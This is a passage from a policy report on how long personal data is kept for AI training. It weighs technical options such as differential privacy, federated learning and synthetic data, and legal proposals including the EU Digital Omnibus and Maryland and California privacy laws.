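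Engineers have applied the same idea to sensors and cameras. *Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams* (Shaowang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that drops sensor readings that reveal who a user is but contribute little to the task. It made users up to 16.7% less identifiable and lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The method limits the data sent to a finished model, so it does not shrink an existing training archive. *Only What's Necessary* (Aslam, Ray and colleagues, 2026) proposes using fewer video frames and blurring or masking parts of them when the task is only to spot unusual events.

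These methods depend on knowing what the system will be used for. A system that detects people walking the wrong way doesn't need their faces. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed task, so its developer cannot easily tell which sentences in the baker's message are unnecessary for training.

The best evidence on how removing data affects language models comes from public web text. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed pages from websites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, which cut the collection by 8%. They then trained models with 1.5 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 on ten general tests, and the one trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8. Also removing 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6, and the differences between the three scores are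 too small to matter.

The result is weaker evidence about training on less text, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, with other pages replacing the missing ones. Despite the small overall effect, the model without the blocked sites was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at rejecting false claims, and in further tests, removing medical publishers' pages reduced biomedical knowledge. The effect was small partly because other sites republish the same articles. That helps a developer who leaves out a newspaper, but it also means that deleting one page about the baker may leave copies of it elsewhere in the collection.

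Apertus is a much larger example, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the January 2025 opt-outs to older web collections too, and filtered out personal information. They report that Apertus rivals or beats comparable models on multilingual tests, which is good evidence that a capable model can be trained under such limits. But there is no otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered text, so the result cannot show how much the removals reduced accuracy. No developer of a leading commercial model appears to have published such a comparison for its users' chats.

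Removing duplicates is usually the easiest way to train on less data, since a model learns little from a second copy. Pruning goes further by removing records that seem poor or redundant, which worked well in Marion and colleagues' experiments on web pages. Staab and colleagues warn that training for just as long on a smaller set repeats each remaining record more often, which raises the risk of memorization. Developers can partly counter this with training methods like the one used for Apertus, which suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages repeated 128 times in training.

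A program that removes records can harm small groups, whichever records it chooses. If it drops unusual records, the model learns less about them. If it drops records that resemble many others, as Ganesh and colleagues expect most such programs to do, the unusual records stay in storage and the people they describe bear more of the risk.

### Training and then deleting

With a rolling window, a company trains on its latest data, deletes it, and repeats the process with the next batch. If the invented company with a million chats a day updated its model every month and then erased that month's chats, it would never store more than 30 million, compared with 1.8 billion under five-year retention.

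Developers can already update a finished model instead of starting again, and Fan and colleagues describe this continued training as the standard way to adapt a model to new knowledge. But if the company had deleted last year's chats, it could not use them to train a better model it designed later. If it found a fault in an old batch, it also could not remove the fault's effects by retraining the model on the rest.

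Updating a model only on new text can also make it worse at things it learned earlier. The company could reduce that problem by keeping a small sample of old chats to mix in with each batch. Rare topics are harder to preserve this way. If one chat in a million concerns a particular rare disease, a 30-day window contains about 30 such chats, and a five-year archive contains about 1,800. A small random sample would probably miss most of those. The company could ask people with the disease for permission to keep their chats longer, which would reduce privacy far less than keeping everyone's.

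A rolling window also leaves in place whatever the model has already memorized.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a model without gathering the records in one place. Suppose a company wants its phone keyboard to predict the next word. It sends the current model to many phones, and each phone trains the model briefly on what its owner has typed. The text stays on the phone, which sends back only the changes to the model's weights. The company averages these changes, updates the model and repeats the process.

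The updates returned in federated learning can still reveal users' messages. Staab and colleagues cite attacks that recovered complete training examples from a single user's update. Developers therefore often combine federated learning with differential privacy and with encryption methods that reveal only the total of all users' updates.

The method suits a keyboard better than a chatbot. A chatbot company normally receives the baker's message to answer it, so training on her phone would not prevent collection, though it could remove one reason to keep the message afterwards. It would also be hard to train a model with many billions of weights on her phone. And because the company never sees the records, it has a harder time finding out why the model works badly for some users.

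### Differential privacy

Differentially private training, which prevented extraction in the experiment by Noor and colleagues, has an exact definition. Let X be a dataset that includes the baker's chat and X′ the same dataset without it. A training process A is differentially private if, for any set of possible outcomes O,

Pr[A(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(X′) ∈ O] + δ

and the same holds with X and X′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

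Suppose training without the baker's chat has a 1% chance of producing a model that says she has kidney disease. If ε is 0.1, including her chat can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%. If ε is 2, the limit is about 7.4%. If ε is 8, the formula gives a figure far above 100%, so it doesn't limit the chance. These limits are worst cases, and a real model may reveal much less.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion weights, trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2, where each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the baker's illness appeared in two such sequences, the limit in the example would rise from 7.4% to about 55%. If it appeared in many more, the guarantee would give the baker little protection.

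The researchers tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorization. But it scored well below Gemma 3, a similar-sized Google model without this protection. VaultGemma got 11% on a general knowledge quiz, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, and 52% on easy science questions, compared with 71%. Sinha and colleagues put its overall usefulness at about the level of unprotected models from five years earlier.

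Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) that VaultGemma also made more things up. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that could not have seen the Wikipedia articles in training, scored 39.1%.

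In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without differential privacy, the model could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. With an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts even at that rate. These thresholds don't apply to every model, since VaultGemma learned a good deal with an ε of 2. This was probably because its training averaged over about half a million sequences at each step, which dilutes the added noise.

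The experiment does show why differential privacy works poorly for rare groups. The method cannot distinguish a private detail about one baker from a useful fact about a rare disease if both appear only a few times. A developer can make up for this with more examples, and Staab and colleagues note that differentially private training generally needs more data to reach the same accuracy. Differential privacy can therefore give a company another reason to collect and keep personal data.

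Adding the noise on each user's device would avoid this problem of trust, because the company would never receive the true record. But it usually harms accuracy much more than adding noise once to a combined result, because every record needs enough noise to hide it on its own.

### Synthetic data as a substitute

A company could also replace its archive with synthetic data. The oven shop could train a model on its real support chats, have it write 20,000 invented ones, and delete the originals. It could then keep the invented chats for testing and retraining.

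The invented chats are safe only if the model that wrote them did not copy real ones. Staab and colleagues explain that synthetic data offers no formal privacy guarantee unless the developer trains that model with differential privacy, which brings back the loss of accuracy. Copying is more likely when the model has few real examples to learn from.

Synthetic data therefore works best where the shop has thousands of similar records, such as questions about how to clean an oven. If only three customers mentioned multiple sclerosis when asking for larger controls, the model might repeat their stories almost unchanged, and the shop would still be storing their health data after deleting their chats. The model might instead leave those stories out, in which case the shop's next support model would learn nothing about what those customers need.

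## Proposals to loosen or tighten retention law

The European Union has one of the strictest laws on keeping personal data, and its governments now want to relax parts of it for AI developers. The United States has no general rule, but Maryland and California have passed limits closer to Europe's.

### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would add Article 88c to the GDPR, which would let a company that needed personal data to develop or operate an AI system rely on legitimate interest instead of asking for consent.

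Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called the clause "not necessary" in a joint opinion of February 2026. They also thought vague wording such as "where appropriate" would make the law less certain, according to Dunkel (2026), in *GDPR Doesn't Need Weakening. It Needs Enforcing*.

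The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, at first opposed the clause too. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the Council explicitly rejected it in a draft of 15 April. The next draft also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and restored the clause as Article 88bis in its draft of 3 September.

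The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but adopted a negotiating position on 21 October. The Council circulated it as document 14756/26, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The table compares current law with the two proposals. The description of the Council's proposal is based on Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

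| Issue | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for AI | Legitimate interest, judged case by case | Article 88c expressly allows legitimate interest | Article 88bis does the same |
| Right to object | People must give reasons, and the company can sometimes refuse | Unconditional | The existing right, for all AI uses of personal data |
| Sensitive data left in training sets | Banned unless an exception applies | New exception; the company removes what it finds, unless that takes disproportionate effort | Exception only for incidental leftovers; the company deletes what it finds, unless that is technically impossible |
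| Pseudonymized data | Personal data, though recent case law allows exceptions for some recipients | New definition of personal data, which leaves out data the holder cannot trace to a person | Same definition as today, but a new Article 25a exempts recipients who cannot identify anyone |
| Reporting breaches to regulators | Within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 96 hours, only if the risk is high; one EU portal | Within 96 hours, only if the risk is high; national portals |

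The proposals differ most on the right to object. Under the Commission's version, a user could tell a chatbot company not to train on their messages, and the company would have to comply. The Council relies on Article 21 of the GDPR, which requires the user to object on grounds relating to their own situation and lets the company refuse if it shows compelling reasons to continue.

The September draft had been even weaker. ETUCE, which represents Europe's teachers' unions, complained in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped the Commission's safeguards covering children, data minimization, transparency and the right to object. Some governments then pressed for a right to object, and the Council added one to its last compromise, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

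Commentators disagree about whether that addition changes anything. The campaign group noyb says Article 21 would have applied anyway, which is true when a company relies on legitimate interest. But a company that uses data to perform a contract does not currently have to honor such objections. Cornelißen reads the Council's version as covering AI uses on any legal ground, which would be a modest extension. Either way, ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that the right to object becomes "largely theoretical" once a developer has trained a model on the data.

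The exception for sensitive data could affect the baker, because her message mentions dialysis. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a spring draft would have excluded data collected through prompts from the exception. Cornelißen lists no such exclusion in the agreed version. A chatbot company could therefore argue that it never set out to collect health data and that users' mentions of their illnesses were incidental. A regulator might reply that a company with millions of users knows some will mention their health.

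The duty to delete sensitive data once it is found is one of the few parts of the package that could shorten retention. But it applies only to data a company finds, so a company that wants to keep its archive intact has a reason not to search thoroughly.

### Whether an archive would still need a purpose

The manager of the oven shop, who wanted to keep old support chats because they might be useful for AI one day, had to pass five tests under the GDPR. Article 88bis would help with only one of them, the need for a legal ground. It refers to Article 6, which lists the legal grounds, whereas purpose limitation, data minimization and storage limitation are in Article 5. In its *Digi* ruling, the EU's highest court treated the requirements of the two articles as separate, so a company with a perfectly good legal ground can still break the law by keeping data too long.

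The manager's plan would still fail. He could not rely on Article 88bis because he has no AI system to develop or operate, and without a purpose for keeping the chats, he could not work out when to delete them. The shop's narrower plan, to train a model that answers questions about ovens, would be easier to justify legally than it is today, but the shop would still have to delete the chats when it finished.

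Purpose limitation is more open to attack. A company normally has to show that training is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, but Article 6(4) waives this test if the new use rests on an EU or national law that protects certain public aims. A developer could argue that Article 88bis is such a law, since those aims include important economic interests and the EU says it wants to become more competitive. The argument looks weak to me in one respect that a court would probably notice:

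Article 88bis would permit companies to pursue their own interests, whereas Article 6(4) refers to laws that are necessary and proportionate to protect the public's interests.

Storage limitation would remain weakest for developers that always have another model to train, because they can always give a reason to keep their data. Article 88bis covers operating an AI system as well as developing one, so a company could also say that it needs old chats to run its chatbot, which has no planned end date. The Commission also proposed a broad definition of scientific research that expressly allows a commercial aim. If that definition reaches the final law, more developers could claim the longer storage periods that the GDPR allows for research.

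Article 25a could lengthen retention more than the AI clause. Suppose the oven shop replaces its customers' names with codes, keeps the key and sells 20,000 chats to an AI developer. If the developer cannot identify the customers, the chats are not personal data in its hands, so it needs no purpose for holding them and can keep them forever. The GDPR still binds the shop and any firm that handles the chats on its behalf. If the developer passes the chats to somebody who can identify the customers, the GDPR applies again.

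The developer may still be able to identify people after removing names and account numbers, since language models have traced some unnamed interviews to their speakers for a few dollars each. The Council wants the EDPB to explain what adequate pseudonymization requires in practice. If the EDPB expects companies to test their data against current models, many archives of free text would probably fail. If it accepts the removal of names as sufficient, Article 25a would create a large loophole in the storage limitation rule.

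A regulator may learn that a company has kept data too long only when the company reports a breach, as Digi did after an ethical hacker got into its forgotten test database. If the change to breach reporting means that companies report only high-risk breaches, regulators will hear about fewer such cases.

### The dispute over decades of stored data

According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the clause would let large technology companies use decades of stored personal data "with virtually no restrictions", provided the use involved AI. The data would include chats and social media posts from people who had never been customers of an AI company. noyb had made the same argument about the leaked draft in September.

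Cornelißen notes that Article 88bis relies on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which includes a balancing test, so a company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people whose data it uses. The Council also requires safeguards, which noyb considers empty because they repeat duties that companies already have.

noyb is right that the clause has no age limit, but "virtually no restrictions" goes too far. On the stricter reading of the GDPR, a company that should have deleted a chat in 2021 cannot lawfully train on it in 2028, and Article 88bis does not cure that. The warning is more convincing for data that companies have good reason to keep, such as old wedding photographs on Facebook, because there only a challenge to the training itself can help. A clause that names AI as a legitimate interest would make such a challenge harder. BEUC, a European consumer group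 quoted by Dunkel, fears that it would create "a legal presumption" in companies' favor.

Sources conflict on how Germany voted. noyb says the Council approved the text "with the support of Germany", but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. Rudl's account of the vote is probably correct because it is more specific and gives reasons from German government circles, including the lack of a prior impact assessment.

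Germany voted no for reasons other than protecting people from AI training. In August, according to Dunkel, it had proposed removing data minimization and the unconditional right to object from the AI safeguards. Its objections in October concerned matters such as trade secrets and cookie banners. noyb may therefore be right that Germany favored the AI clause while opposing the package as a whole.

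Other governments objected to the clause. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, according to Ströbele Romero, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark kept pushing for further changes.

None of these proposals is law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can't negotiate with the Council until it does. Its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, said at an event in September that for her there were no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the center-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

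### Maryland and California

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, lets a company collect only the personal data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the person requested. For sensitive data the test is "strictly necessary", and it covers using and storing the data as well as collecting it. Unlike most American privacy laws, the Act does not let a company avoid the stricter test by getting consent.

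Suppose the baker lived in Maryland. A chatbot company needs her message about dialysis to answer her, and perhaps to show her the conversation later, but training its next model is not part of the service she requested. If her message counts as sensitive, the company would struggle to justify keeping it for training, even if she had clicked "agree".

The Act treats health information as sensitive when a company uses it to identify somebody's health status. A chatbot company could argue that the word "dialysis" is not sensitive data because the company stores it but never uses it to classify anyone as a patient. For ordinary data, the necessity test applies to collection and sets no date for deletion, so it does less to stop a company from keeping data it was entitled to collect.

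California's Consumer Privacy Act is more permissive. Since 2023 it has required companies to collect, use, keep and share personal data only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context of collection. They must also tell people how long they will keep each category of data, or how they will decide. A company can disclose product improvement as a purpose, much as it can under the federal children's privacy rule. It would then have to argue that its customers could reasonably expect it to store their data for five years for training.

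California has gone further with data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Under the Delete Act of 2023, Californians can ask every registered broker to erase their data with a single request, instead of writing to each one. They file the request through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, which opened in January 2026. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days, delete the data of everyone who has asked, and keep deleting any new data they acquire about those people.

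The penalty is $200 per request for each day a broker fails to delete the data. A broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. This gives brokers a strong reason to delete, since the penalty far exceeds the few cents a record might be worth for training. From 2028, brokers will also need an independent audit every three years.

The platform does not cover the baker's chats held by OpenAI, because she deals with OpenAI directly. She would have to delete those herself. The platform could cover a firm that buys other companies' archives and resells them to AI developers, if the firm counts as a broker and the records still identify people.

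Congress could override these state laws. The American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan proposal from 2024, would have replaced most of them with a national privacy law, and California's privacy agency opposed it for that reason. The bill would also have limited companies nationwide to data they needed for a requested service or for one of a list of permitted purposes. That would clearly have helped people in states with no privacy law, but its effect on Marylanders would have depended largely on how broadly companies could read the list. The full House never voted on the bill.

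### Japan and South Korea

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, proposed in 2025 to relax consent rules for AI development that counts as producing statistics. A company could give personal data to a developer without the consent of the people concerned, and the developer could collect sensitive information that was already public. Both companies would have to publish certain details and agree in writing that the developer would use the data only for such development.

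The argument for allowing training on personal data while banning other uses is that a developer who wants general patterns has no interest in any particular person. This fairly describes the aim of training but is a poorer guide to the risk, since a thief could still read the developer's copy and a model can memorize details the developer never wanted. The ban would limit retention only if it also led developers to delete the data when training ended.

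South Korea has both eased and enforced its rules. Since 2020 its law has let companies use pseudonymized data without consent for statistics, scientific research (which can include industrial research) and archiving in the public interest. But in January 2025 its privacy regulator ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have enough money in their accounts. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had sent Alipay the underlying data on about 40 million people without their consent. The model had a narrow purpose, like the models American regulators have ordered companies to destroy.

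### What each tool would change in a company's decision

The rule for keeping or deleting data can be used to compare proposed remedies. In the earlier example, the company expected the baker's chat to provide 20 cents of training value, less 1 cent for storage and 6 cents for the risk of a breach, so keeping it would bring a gain of 13 cents. The table shows how invented versions of five tools would change that gain.

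| Tool | What it changes | Company's expected gain from keeping the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum period | Keeping the chat becomes unlawful after a set date | Depends on the penalty and the chance of being caught |
| Expiry of training rights | The chance of lawful training falls to zero | −7 cents |
| Deletion audits, with a 20% chance of a $1 fine | Adds an expected fine of 20 cents | −7 cents |
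| Liability for the baker's full $20 loss | Raises the expected cost of a breach from 6 to 46 cents | −27 cents |
| Consent before reuse, if one person in ten agrees | Cuts the expected training value to 2 cents | −5 cents |

A fixed maximum period is the simplest rule to state, but someone has to decide how long it should be. Suppose the chance of a breach is 2% a year, and the company has to hold the chat for some time before it can train on it. Counting only its own costs, the company would benefit from holding the chat for up to about three years. Counting the baker's possible loss as well reduces that limit to about five months. A lawmaker who knew these figures could set a maximum near five months, but real figures differ between kinds of data, and the same maximum would be far too short for medical records and longer than necessary for an abandoned sign-up form.

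Companies may also treat a maximum retention period as the normal one, as one organization in the European regulators' survey did. A maximum therefore works better alongside a duty to delete the data earlier when the purpose ends.

If training rights expired, a company could keep storing a chat for the user but could not train on it after, say, two years. This suits data that people want to keep, such as the wedding photographs on Facebook, where a storage limit would penalize the user rather than the company. LinkedIn accepted something similar in Ireland when it shortened the period from which it would draw training data. If nobody else wanted the data, the company would have no reason to keep paying to store it, and in the example it would save 7 cents by deleting the chat.

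If a rule let companies keep old chats for their users but barred training on them after a deadline, a company could still train on everything just before the deadline, and the model would retain whatever it had memorized. Outsiders would also find a breach hard to detect, because an old chat used for training looks the same on the company's servers as one kept for its user.

Audits would make companies more likely to be caught keeping data they should have deleted. Raising that chance from 1% to 20% would cut the fine needed to make deletion the cheaper choice from $13 to 65 cents per chat. Audits can also catch failures that no fine would deter because the company doesn't know about them, such as Amazon's errors in deleting Alexa users' locations. An auditor could open test accounts, write chats containing invented details, delete the chats, and later search the company's backups and training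 sets for those details. The auditor would need access to systems full of other people's data, which is itself a risk.

Liability for stale data would make a company pay the victims if a breach exposed records it should already have deleted. The company could still keep data that was worth the risk, and insurers would have a reason to ask how old a client's records were before setting a premium. But victims often cannot prove which breach harmed them, and liability would do little to deter a startup that is about to close.

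California lets victims of some breaches claim at least $100 each without proving a loss, if the company failed to take reasonable security measures. Because the minimum applies per person and per incident, a company would owe a user the same $100 minimum whether it lost one month of her chats or five years of them. To discourage long retention, the amount would have to rise with the quantity or age of the data.

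A rule requiring consent before reuse would make a company ask people before training AI on data it had collected for another purpose. It would have helped Google users whose years-old settings came to cover AI training. Many people, including those who had abandoned their accounts, would never answer, and under an opt-in rule the company would have to exclude their data. People who agreed might differ from those who did not, so the company might learn less about some groups, such as people with serious illnesses.

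A company that expected this rule would probably ask for permission at the start, when people are in a hurry to use the product. Anthropic's pop-up for Claude users, which had training switched on by default, is an example. If lawmakers allowed that kind of consent, the rule would protect people whose data was already archived far better than people who signed up later.
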